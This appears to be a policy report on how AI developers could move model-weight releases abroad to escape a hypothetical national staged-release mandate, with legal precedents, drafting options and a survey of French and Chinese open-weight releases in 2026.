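# Jurisdictional arbitrage against national mandates on staged release of AI models

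## What a staging mandate requires and where its reach ends

A staging mandate legally requires an AI developer to widen access to a model in steps, with a waiting period or an evidence test between them. The developer might first let customers use the model over the internet, later let them adapt it on the developer's own servers, and finally publish it for anyone to download. One way around the mandate is jurisdictional arbitrage, in which the developer arranges its release so that a more lenient country's law applies. Companies have long done the same with taxes and ship registration. It can be much cheaper with an AI model, because only a file has to cross the border.

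That file holds the model's weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines weights as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. Training sets their values, and whoever copies them has copied the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs without giving it access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel prefer this term to "open source" because many developers who call a model open withhold the training data or the full code.

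People mostly find such models on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes weights. The best known is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count. Alibaba runs a similar hub in China called ModelScope.

Staged release began as a voluntary practice. In an early example, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, ending with the largest. NTIA says the purpose is to allow time for safety research and to reveal the risks at each stage before more people get access. Mandating staged release is a newer idea. The *Policy Approaches* chapter of NTIA's report lists a mandate among the restrictions the US government could impose. It cites a public comment by Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to withhold weights until a period of restricted access had passed without substantial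 harm. NTIA did not recommend a mandate. In July 2024, it judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently.

### The ladder of stages

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines Lab, describes the steps of a staged release. Thinking Machines is an American company that publishes open-weight models and runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The first step is to give a limited group inference access, which lets them run the trained model to get answers. The developer keeps nearly all its control, since it picks the users, can watch what they ask and can cut any of them off. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way, to a small set of trusted organisations that could use the head start to prepare their defences.

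The next stage is monitored general access, in which the developer no longer chooses who uses the model. It has to find misuse among users it doesn't know, often after the misuse has begun. It can still tighten its filters quickly or close an account, and it learns what people try to do with the model while it can stop them.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control than hosted inference does. Fine-tuning is additional training that adapts a model to new data or a new task, and on a service like Tinker customers bring their own data, training loops and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces). The weights stay on the provider's servers, but the provider no longer decides alone how the model behaves. Some customers will use that freedom to weaken the model's safeguards, which NTIA notes is possible through an API as well as with downloaded weights. Thinking Machines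 concedes that the worst possible misuse is greater at this stage than with inference alone, but argues that the risk is lower than with publishing the weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in this stage of release, but its point about control holds because the provider keeps the weights.

A developer loses all of these controls at once when it releases downloadable weights. Users can retrain the model, share it, and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, moderate use, or withdraw access. They can also train out any safeguards the developer built into the model.

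Thinking Machines does not treat these stages as a fixed sequence that must end in publication. Each step should depend on what was learned from the previous one, and the company leaves open what evidence should justify a step or halt progress. A legislature would have to settle that question by writing either a calendar or an evidence test. Anyone can check a calendar, but it runs out whether or not anybody has learned anything. An evidence test fits the purpose better but gives the developer and regulator much more to argue about. Speed matters under both, and Thinking Machines warns that stages have to move fast enough for the defenders' lessons to stay relevant, given how quickly the models improve.

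### Why the last stage carries the weight

A regulator can reverse breaches of the earlier stages, for example by ordering a developer to close an API that it opened to the public too soon. But publishing the weights has "no undo button", in the words of Özcan and colleagues. A hub can take the weights down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them by other routes. The French developer Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model without needing a hub. As NTIA recounts, it distributed the weights over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass files among themselves and no single party can stop them.

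A copy of a model's weights on a server in one country can be downloaded in nearly every other, so the country with the most lenient rule can in effect set the release date for everyone. The reporter Tony Peng says weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy (2026) quotes him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* but disagrees, arguing that people need a hub to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. MacCarthy has a point about ordinary users, and large models do tend to run in commercial data centres. But a determined attacker needs only one successful download. Pressure on hubs and cloud companies reduces how many people use a copy after its release, but it does not restore the stage that the developer skipped.

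### The position in December 2026, and a hypothetical mandate

No country appears to have a binding rule that stages the release of open-weight models, and the American and Chinese texts that come nearest are proposals. The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit certain models for a government review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before deployment. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill was introduced on November 10 and sent to committee, while the current executive order is voluntary and expressly authorises no licensing. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the White House planned to exempt open models even from that voluntary review. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and Lau, Frame and colleagues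 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what the incoming Democratic majorities would do about AI. State laws in New York, California and Illinois are further along, but the duties listed in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which are published safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, do not require developers to release models in stages. In October, China proposed requiring export licences for some advanced AI technologies, including model weights above certain thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the licensing plan as a proposal on November 20, although an interim duty to register such exports already applies. The EU's AI Act is binding, but for open-weight models its accompanying code of practice concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release and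 does not require staged access.

The example here therefore has to be an invented mandate, passed by a hypothetical country A. When a developer first offers a new model to outsiders, it must offer only monitored API access for 90 days. For the next 90 days, it may also let vetted customers fine-tune the model on its servers. It may not publish the weights until day 180. To keep the example simple, the rule sets only dates and has no evidence test. The wait is three times the longest review in the American bill.

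The 180-day delay would mainly give country A's defenders time to work with the model before attackers have it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off, in which a policymaker chooses legal liability and the timing of access together. Depending on the values of the economic model's parameters, the best choice is to withhold the technology, stage access, or release it at once. The more valuable wide availability is, the shorter the staging window should be. In Gans's model, the attacker has no access while the defenders prepare. Country A can promise that only if nobody publishes the weights elsewhere in the meantime. If they appear in country B on day 10, A's defenders have had ten days to prepare, and A's law-abiding developers and customers must still wait the other 170.

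### Territorial hooks

Country A must specify whose releases the rule governs. It needs a territorial hook, a fact that ties a release to A and so brings it under A's law. The developers the rule binds are called covered developers.

One way to set a mandate's reach is by where the developer is headquartered. If country A's rule applies to every company headquartered in A, it covers their releases anywhere in the world, including from a server in country B. It doesn't cover companies headquartered elsewhere, however many people in A download their models.

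A mandate can also apply based on where the developer made the model. Export controls often work this way, since they depend more on where goods or technology come from than on who is selling them. China's interim registration duty is a current example. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the duty applies when a Chinese company wants to sell or license listed technology abroad, or let a foreign entity take ownership or control of it. According to the same article, it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, because a model is not a physical item like an ingot of gallium. Where a model was made can also be unclear, because a company can train it in one country and fine-tune it in another. The statute would have to specify which of the two counts.

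A mandate can also apply based on where the developer offers the model, as the EU AI Act does. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes the Act as covering systems and models that a provider places on the market or puts into service in the Union, as well as cases where someone uses the output there or the deployer is based there. In the Act, "placing on the market" means first making a model available in the Union. The provider's home country makes no difference, and providers from outside the Union have to appoint a representative inside it. For country A, this basis covers the most releases, since A's residents can open a public download page wherever the server is. It also leads to disputes about whether a developer whose page in B blocks visitors from A has offered them the model.

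The choice of hook can determine whether a company has broken the law. Suppose a company headquartered in country A trains its model in B and publishes the weights on day 10 through a hub in C, with A's internet addresses blocked. If the hook is the developer's base, the company has broken A's law. Under either of the other two hooks, it probably has not. A could write all three into its statute, and the remaining gaps would then have more to do with enforcement than with drafting.

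### Making a rule and enforcing it

A state can make rules about conduct abroad much more freely than it can enforce them there. International lawyers call these two powers prescriptive and enforcement jurisdiction. The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. Country A can thus declare that its 180 days bind a developer in B, but it cannot send inspectors to B to seize a server, and it would need the help of B's courts to collect a fine there. A's own leverage is limited to what the developer has within A's borders, such as offices, staff, bank accounts and customers.

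A government order to a domestic company can change access to a model worldwide if the company still holds the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the letter would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

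MacCarthy argues that the real enforcement problem is offshore facilities, companies and customers, not open weights. That seems half right, because open weights are a problem too. A national regulator has no one to compel directly offshore, but a closed model there still needs a company to run it and serve customers in country A, and A can put pressure on that company through its sales or payments. Someone in A who has downloaded the weights no longer needs a foreign company.

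### Arbitrage and outside supply

The objection that developers "will just do it abroad" can refer to two different problems. In jurisdictional arbitrage, a developer covered by the mandate moves its release, or part of its operations, so that the mandate no longer applies. In outside supply, a developer the mandate never covered publishes a comparable model on its own schedule. NTIA raises both problems in its case against restrictions. It says that limits on open weights could push investment and talent to more permissive jurisdictions, and that the risks will persist whatever the US does if other countries with capable developers do not impose similar limits.

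Arbitrage and outside supply differ in what would have happened without the mandate. With arbitrage, A's own rule caused the move, and A can often respond by choosing a better jurisdictional hook or by holding a parent company answerable for its subsidiaries. With outside supply, the foreign release would have happened anyway. If Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, publishes a new model while a developer in A is on day 40 of staging, neither has evaded the mandate. A might claim authority over Moonshot because people in A can download the model, but that claim is hard to enforce if Moonshot has nothing in A worth seizing.

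The distinction also helps in judging how much damage an evasion does. When a comparable model is already downloadable, a developer that avoids the 180-day period adds little danger, but the period was also providing little safety. (Thinking Machines reasoned this way when it published the weights of its own Inkling models.) When the covered developer is well ahead of everyone else, outside supply hardly matters for the time being, and a single act of arbitrage can eliminate the mandate's entire benefit.

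In practice, evasion by A's developers and competition from foreign ones reinforce each other. A developer in A that sees foreign rivals winning users with immediate releases has a stronger motive to move its own releases abroad. A company that actually relocates its researchers and computing eventually becomes another foreign developer, rather than a domestic one avoiding A's law.

### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

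Developers can escape country A's rule by avoiding it legally or evading it illegally. A's legislators would not object to some kinds of avoidance, such as a developer deciding to sell only API access and never publish its weights, so that it never reaches the last stage. Evasion breaks the law, as when a developer uploads the weights on day 10 under a false name or invents the monitoring records for its first 90 days.

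The contested cases lie between these. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, defeats its intent, and is more profitable than compliance. In one of their precedents, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. A developer in A could do something similar without going abroad. It could open its API on day 0 to a single friendly customer, let the 90 days pass without any testing, do the same with fine-tuning, and publish on day 180. This would meet the schedule but leave defenders no better prepared.

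Arbitrage can fall under any of these headings, often depending on how the hook is worded. Suppose a company in A sends the weights to an affiliate in B, which publishes them on day 10. If A's statute covers affiliates, that is evasion. If it covers only companies established in A, the same upload is avoision, and A has no offence to prosecute, so its remedy is to amend the statute. If the company moved its whole business to B before developing the model, the result looks like lawful avoidance. Outside supply fits none of the headings, because the foreign developer had no duty to escape.

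Yew and colleagues also explain why large companies might favour avoision, the middle ground between avoidance and evasion. They cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to look for a way out. But the Act's fines run to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so companies also have a reason to stay within the letter of the law. The argument should carry over to a staging mandate, where the main burden of compliance is delay. It is still largely a prediction, because there was little documented avoision of the AI Act to study when they wrote in 2025, and they relied on precedents from other fields.

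## How a covered developer could move its release abroad

A covered developer that wants to publish its weights early has to consider how country A could change its statute, as well as what the statute says now. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models this back-and-forth as a three-step game. The article offers a framework with historical examples but does not measure how often companies move.

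### The regulatory game

The government goes first, deciding whether to regulate. If it does, it normally starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has police, staff and information and so can find and punish violations more cheaply than abroad. For most activities, a domestic rule works well enough.

The company can then adapt its product, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules and keep serving its old customers from there. Lancieri and colleagues call that last option evasion even when it is lawful, so their term covers most of what counts here as jurisdictional arbitrage. How difficult it is depends heavily on the product. A carmaker can build abroad, but its cars must still come in through a port, where officials can seize them. Digital products don't pass through a port. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States,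 where it could rely on the fair-use defence in American copyright law. People in Europe could use the service, but European copyright law did not apply to copying done in America.

In the last step, the government either accepts the move or extends its rules to cover it. American and European competition authorities once pursued only cartels formed on their own territory, but later claimed jurisdiction over any cartel that raised prices there. The CLOUD Act is a more direct example. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI any emails stored in European data centres, Congress passed the act in 2018 to make American companies hand over data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever the server is.

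The government and companies may respond to each other several times before reaching a stable outcome. The government may end up not regulating, companies may comply or leave the market, or some may comply while others get away with not complying. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even for digital goods, partly because companies anticipate the government's response, but this is their judgement and they don't support it with a count of cases.

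Closing a legal gap after someone has exploited it is less effective when the developer has released open weights. Microsoft still held the emails when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, so investigators could then get the emails the court had denied them. If a developer publishes weights through country B and country A's legislature then closes the gap, the amendment helps only with later models. Country A therefore has a reason to write a broad rule at the start instead of waiting for someone to exploit a narrow one.

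Governments rarely start by extending their rules abroad. Lancieri and colleagues explain that when several countries do this, companies face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties that they cannot escape by moving. Companies may have to build regional versions of a product, which makes it worse or more expensive, and other governments may retaliate. Country B also has its own interests. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs and exports they brought gave it a reason to go further, while Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its terms. Country B would gain much less from hosting an upload than Ireland gained from hosting offices, so countries seem more likely to compete for laboratories than for early releases.

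### When moving pays

A simple condition shows what the developer has to weigh. It is an illustration and comes from no published model. The developer moves its release if

G > M + pF + H

where G is the gain from releasing earlier, M is the cost of moving, p is the chance that A imposes a penalty, F is the size of that penalty, and H is the business the developer would lose at home.

Anyone can download open weights for free, so a developer gains mostly indirectly from releasing them early. Businesses that build on a model may later pay its developer for hosting or support, and an early release can win them before a rival does. Suppose that publishing on day 10 instead of day 180 is worth $60 million to a developer in A, and that moving the release costs $10 million. The fine would be $100 million, but A's statute is vague about foreign affiliates, so the developer puts the chance of paying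 it at 20%, for an expected penalty of $20 million. It also expects to lose $15 million of business from government customers who resent the move. These costs total $45 million, so the developer expects to gain $15 million by moving the release.

Now suppose that A amends the statute to cover affiliates, and the chance of a fine rises to 60% while everything else stays the same. The expected penalty is now $60 million and the total cost of moving the release is $85 million, so the developer stays and waits. With these numbers, the developer stays whenever the chance of a fine is above 35%, so A can deter the move without making a fine certain.

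A could also reduce the incentive to move by shortening the wait, though this would give defenders less time. If the gain from releasing early grows evenly with time, a release on day 10 of a 90-day mandate would be only 80 days early and worth about $28 million, less than the original $45 million cost of moving.

The condition includes only the developer's own gains and losses. Harm from attackers who get the model early falls mostly on other people, so moving can be profitable for the developer even when the release does far more than $60 million in damage. Pressure from foreign rivals that release immediately raises G.

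### A foreign affiliate publishes the weights

The easiest arrangement is for a parent company to train the model in jurisdiction A, which mandates staged release, and for an affiliate in jurisdiction B to publish it. If A's statute leaves out affiliates, it no longer covers the release on the basis of where the developer is located. If the affiliate blocks visitors from A, the statute may also not apply on the basis of where the model is offered.

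The release is still connected to A in other ways, because the parent trained the model there, its staff there probably prepared the release, and it controls the affiliate. The weights also had to leave A, and that transfer is the last point at which A can stop the release. An export licence would apply then, and ChinaTalk (2026) suggests that China's new registration form may already cover code that companies share within a corporate group.

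A rule on internal transfers would be awkward to write, though, because a developer that serves customers around the world has ordinary reasons to keep copies of its weights in foreign data centres. If A treats every such copy as a release, it disrupts the monitored API access that its own mandate prescribes for the first 90 days. If A exempts them all, the affiliate in B can lawfully receive the weights, and A has to rely on controlling what happens to them afterwards.

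### The affiliate also trains the model

When the affiliate also trains the model, A can no longer base jurisdiction on where the model was made or on the export of finished weights. It can still base jurisdiction on the parent's control of the affiliate, and it may also be able to use whatever the parent contributed, such as training code, money, or engineers in A who directed the work remotely. Lancieri and colleagues see a similar incentive to train abroad in European copyright law, which may not cover training outside the EU even when the developer sells the model inside it.

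The closest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of software that used keys longer than 40 bits, since longer keys are harder to break. RSA Data Security, a Californian company, had campaigned against the limit for years. In January 1999 it opened an affiliate in Brisbane and began selling a security toolkit called BSAFE SSL-C worldwide, with keys of any length. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999) reports that the arrangement took months of negotiation with the Commerce Department.

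The department agreed on the condition that no American technology or personnel be involved in making the product, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Bellovin (1999), *RSA's Australian deal*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. RSA therefore built the product on SSLeay, a free program by two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, and hired them. WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, a notice from the law firm that advised RSA, confirms that the firm worked with the department to set up the subsidiary.

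RSA owned the affiliate throughout, so the department was willing to overlook the parent's control as long as the technology and the staff were foreign. Salz (1999), however, recalled in a reply on the same mailing list that two years earlier the same law firm had told another organisation that a wholly owned subsidiary of an American company was subject to the American rules. Either the department's consent or the strict separation may explain the difference. Until the regulator took a position, it was uncertain whether ownership alone brought a subsidiary under the rules.

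RSA's president, Bidzos, played down the export limit as a motive. But Tech Monitor reported that he also said making encryption software offshore was the only way to compete worldwide with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies of Ireland. So the case looks like arbitrage in response to foreign supply. A capable product already existed in Australia, beyond American control, and RSA bought access to it. Blocking the deal would have kept RSA out of the market but would not have made strong encryption any less available.

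The rest of the company did not move. RSA Security's *Form 10-Q* (1999), a quarterly filing by the parent company under its new name, reports that the United States accounted for $109.9 million of its $156.1 million revenue in the first nine months of that year, or about 70%. A company that earns so much of its revenue at home has a lot to lose by defying its government, and RSA asked permission first. Washington was also relaxing the limits by then, so the case is weak evidence of how a government determined to keep them would have responded.

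An AI developer would find the same condition much harder to meet. Its affiliate would need its own researchers, training code and computing power, none of them from A. Two people had already written most of what RSA needed, whereas a leading model takes a large team and a data centre. The condition would therefore be a strong one to copy in a staging mandate. A weaker rule, based only on where the computers were, would let a team in A run the training remotely.

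### A foreign co-owner releases the model

Companies often develop models together, and a partner in B may have its own copy of the weights and its own right to publish them. If the partner publishes them on day 10, most of A's usual grounds for jurisdiction don't apply. The partner has no parent in A, and if it received the weights during development, there is no suspicious transfer just before release. A can still regulate its own developer, including any staff or computing the developer supplied and any contract in which it could have required the partner to wait. A has to decide whether failing to include that requirement is itself an offence.

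Something like this happened with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stability AI, then based in London, chose to release it in stages. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first release to researchers, with a public release to follow. It credits the work to a team led by Patrick Esser of Runway, an American company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich. Stability published earlier versions but held back version 1.5. Runway then published that version on Hugging Face, where the model's page dates from 20 October 2022 (Hugging Face, 2022).

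Stability requested a takedown and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the repository and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, pointed to the model's open licence, and thanked Stability for donating the computing. Stability withdrew its request, and the model remained available.

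The dispute shows that a developer can't rely on its own release schedule when a partner has the weights and has made no binding promise to wait. Stability had paid for the computing, but that did not give it a veto it was willing to defend. Its earlier licence may also have weakened its position. A commenter in the thread argued that the licence let anyone distribute derivatives of the model and that version 1.5 was one, but no court tested that reading.

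No law required Stability to stage its release, so Runway did not evade one, and it had not moved. Commenters guessed that worries about sexual imagery and pressure from a member of Congress had caused the delay. The early release may not have added much danger, since people could already download version 1.4 and switch off its filter.

### The whole company moves

A developer can also leave A altogether by moving its headquarters, researchers and computing. A can then no longer claim jurisdiction based on where the company is headquartered or, for new models, where it trains them. A may still regulate what the company offers to people in A, and it may claim authority over technology built there before the move. Staff who stay behind also give A a connection to the company, as does a later sale to a foreign buyer.

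Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), moved from China to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy it. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the country's main economic planning agency led a security review, and the parties had to reverse the sale. ChinaTalk argues that one trigger for China's new registration duty in effect writes this outcome into export-control law, so that moving abroad would no longer take a company outside Chinese jurisdiction.

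China still acted on the basis of Manus's origins after the company moved its base. But the case concerned the ownership of a company, not the publication of model weights against a government's wishes. An acquisition takes time and has identifiable parties, and a government can have it reversed, which it cannot do with published weights. It is also unclear from the case why Manus moved. Access to foreign investors and customers would be an ordinary motive for a startup, and ChinaTalk does not attribute the move to a rule about releasing models.

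For a developer in A, a full move is slow and expensive, and it has to happen before the valuable model exists. The developer can leave the other arrangements until it has a model worth releasing early. A sudden move is therefore a poor way to avoid a single 180-day wait, although a company that expects the same wait for every model may still consider moving worthwhile.

### Drafting against the move

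Country A can address the affiliate structures with a control test, which would apply the mandate to any company that a covered developer controls, wherever that company is. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have covered foreign companies that an American company owns or controls, and the American parent pays the penalty for a breach. The CLOUD Act similarly applies to the company that holds the data, wherever the server is.

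Control is hard to define. If the law sets the threshold at half of the voting shares, a developer can keep 49% and secure the rest of its influence through contracts. A broader test would also depend on who appoints the directors, pays for the computing, and can decide when to publish. It would cover more of these arrangements, but also genuine joint ventures whose members could not tell in advance whether the rule applied to them.

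A related clause counts affiliates as one developer, so a company cannot escape a law's size threshold by splitting itself into smaller ones. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which it defines as one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act appears to use the same test, after amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law.

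However, counting revenue together does not determine who is responsible for a release. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trained, or began to train, a sufficiently large model. If a foreign affiliate did all the training, it is the obvious developer, and the definition alone does not transfer its duties to the Californian parent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state laws with their foreign counterparts, notes that both SB 53 and RAISE place obligations only on model developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have bound computing providers and auditors. These limits have not been a serious problem for laws about published safety frameworks and incident reports, but a legislature that used the same definitions for a staging mandate would leave developers partly able to avoid it through a foreign affiliate.

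A can deal with foreign partners by making it an offence to cause an early release. The offence would then be an act in A, such as sending the weights, approving the publication date or paying for the upload. The Iran sanctions are again a precedent, because they bar Americans from approving or financing a foreigner's deal that would be illegal for an American to make. A could go further and require a covered developer to get every partner's promise to respect the schedule before sharing any weights. Such a promise might have prevented the quarrel over Stable Diffusion 1.5 if Stability had asked for it before Runway had the model.

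Because a legislature cannot foresee every structure, it may add an anti-circumvention clause against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid the mandate. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. It would have directed courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. Such clauses require evidence of purpose, however, and a company can usually give a plausible reason for having a foreign office.

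A developer could also exploit a research exemption. Yew and colleagues include a similar case among their precedents: Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in international whaling rules, which it justified as research. A staging mandate would probably need to let developers share weights with outside researchers during the waiting period, because the period is partly meant for finding problems. Without limits on who counts as a researcher and what they may do with the weights, that exemption would give a friendly foreign partner a lawful copy on day 1.

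In the illustration, all of these clauses work by raising the chance of a penalty, so they deter only companies with something to lose in A. They also restrict A's own companies more than their foreign competitors, which gives A's companies more reason to leave altogether.

### Does regulation drive developers abroad?

Companies and politicians often warn that strict rules will drive AI developers away, but they do not always mean that developers will relocate. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI listed regulatory arbitrage among China's advantages and blamed individual American states for creating it with their own AI laws. In that argument, Chinese developers gain because their American rivals have extra duties, so it is mainly about supply from abroad.

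In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI opened an office in Dublin later that year. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a broader economic argument. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* quotes eight Democratic members of Congress who told the state's governor they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on its innovation economy. The governor vetoed the bill, so it is unknown whether developers would have left.

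Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that a country can stay ahead without giving up safety rules. His reasons are that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He also doubts that the speed gained from deregulation matters much, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

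Abiri's evidence bears only partly on staged release. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Research laboratories, like factories, are expensive to move, so these findings are somewhat reassuring for a government worried about losing its laboratories. But publishing a file through a foreign affiliate costs far less. Abiri's point about fast diffusion also complicates the case for a mandate. If rivals catch up within months, a developer gains little from escaping the rules, but a comparable foreign model may also be in circulation before a 180-day wait ends.

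The evidence from Europe is mostly about delayed releases. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta chose not to release their latest AI models there because of the regulatory environment. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) says Microsoft delayed the European launch of its AI assistant over uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law. FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported launch delays. The ITIF and FII Institute publications both argue against heavy regulation, and a report of a delay does not establish how long it lasted or how much of it the law caused. Even if the reports are accurate, they describe companies withholding products from Europe rather than moving their operations abroad.

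A staging mandate is also meant to delay release, so a delay would be less of a threat to country A than a developer publishing its weights everywhere except A. Attackers could still find a copy, but A's law-abiding companies would go without one.

There is much less evidence of relocation. In a ProMarket summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that the US government's turn towards deregulation in January 2025 may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States, but they name none that had done so. RSA moved one line of products and kept its headquarters. Manus did move, for reasons that remain unclear. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer relocating to escape a rule about when it could release a model.

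That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, since no country has yet had a binding staging rule for developers to avoid. A developer that published through a foreign affiliate also would not show up in figures on company moves, because its headquarters, staff and laboratories would stay where they were.

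## Open-weight developers outside the mandate: France and China

Even if every developer in country A obeys the 180-day rule, people in A can download models from companies the rule doesn't cover. The best known are Mistral AI in Paris and four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. What A's mandate achieves depends largely on how soon one of them publishes the weights of a model as capable as the ones A's developers are holding back.

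### Recent releases

Mistral relied on torrents to distribute Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 but no longer does. It put Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model with a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, on Hugging Face and several commercial clouds.

Mistral's newest large model, Large 4, went through a short staged release that no law required. Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral Large 4* (news.at) and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) report that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. In the meantime, Mistral had trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. The published model was therefore stronger than the one outsiders had tried. A staging mandate would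 have to specify how much retraining restarts the preview period, or a developer could preview a weak version and then publish a strong one.

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 52 billion of them at each step. Its licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, allows further training and commercial use, but companies need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement restricts law-abiding hosting companies much more than attackers. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. It reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals through further training. The EU AI Act imposes duties on Mistral but does not require a waiting period.

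Chinese developers released models in quick succession in 2026. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to customers on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. TechInformed later confirmed that Moonshot had released them under a custom licence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026).

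Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested it during the wait. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, reports that Z.ai has also published a smaller, 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under an MIT licence. These pauses show that developers outside a mandate may stage their releases anyway, although the pauses lasted two or three weeks rather than six months.

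Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, could distribute its weights entirely through its own hub, ModelScope. In practice, Chinese weights are also easy to get from Hugging Face, where CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek models for its tests.

Developers use these models heavily. Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models, looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of hosted models. Eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The ranking measures hosted use, so it excludes downloads and everyone who runs the weights privately. Popularity did not bring much revenue. The Linux Foundation found that closed providers took 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between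 May and September 2025.

### Measuring the open-model lag

The open-model lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in a downloadable one. Researchers usually measure it by taking a new open model, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached its score that much earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model was already well ahead, scoring 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

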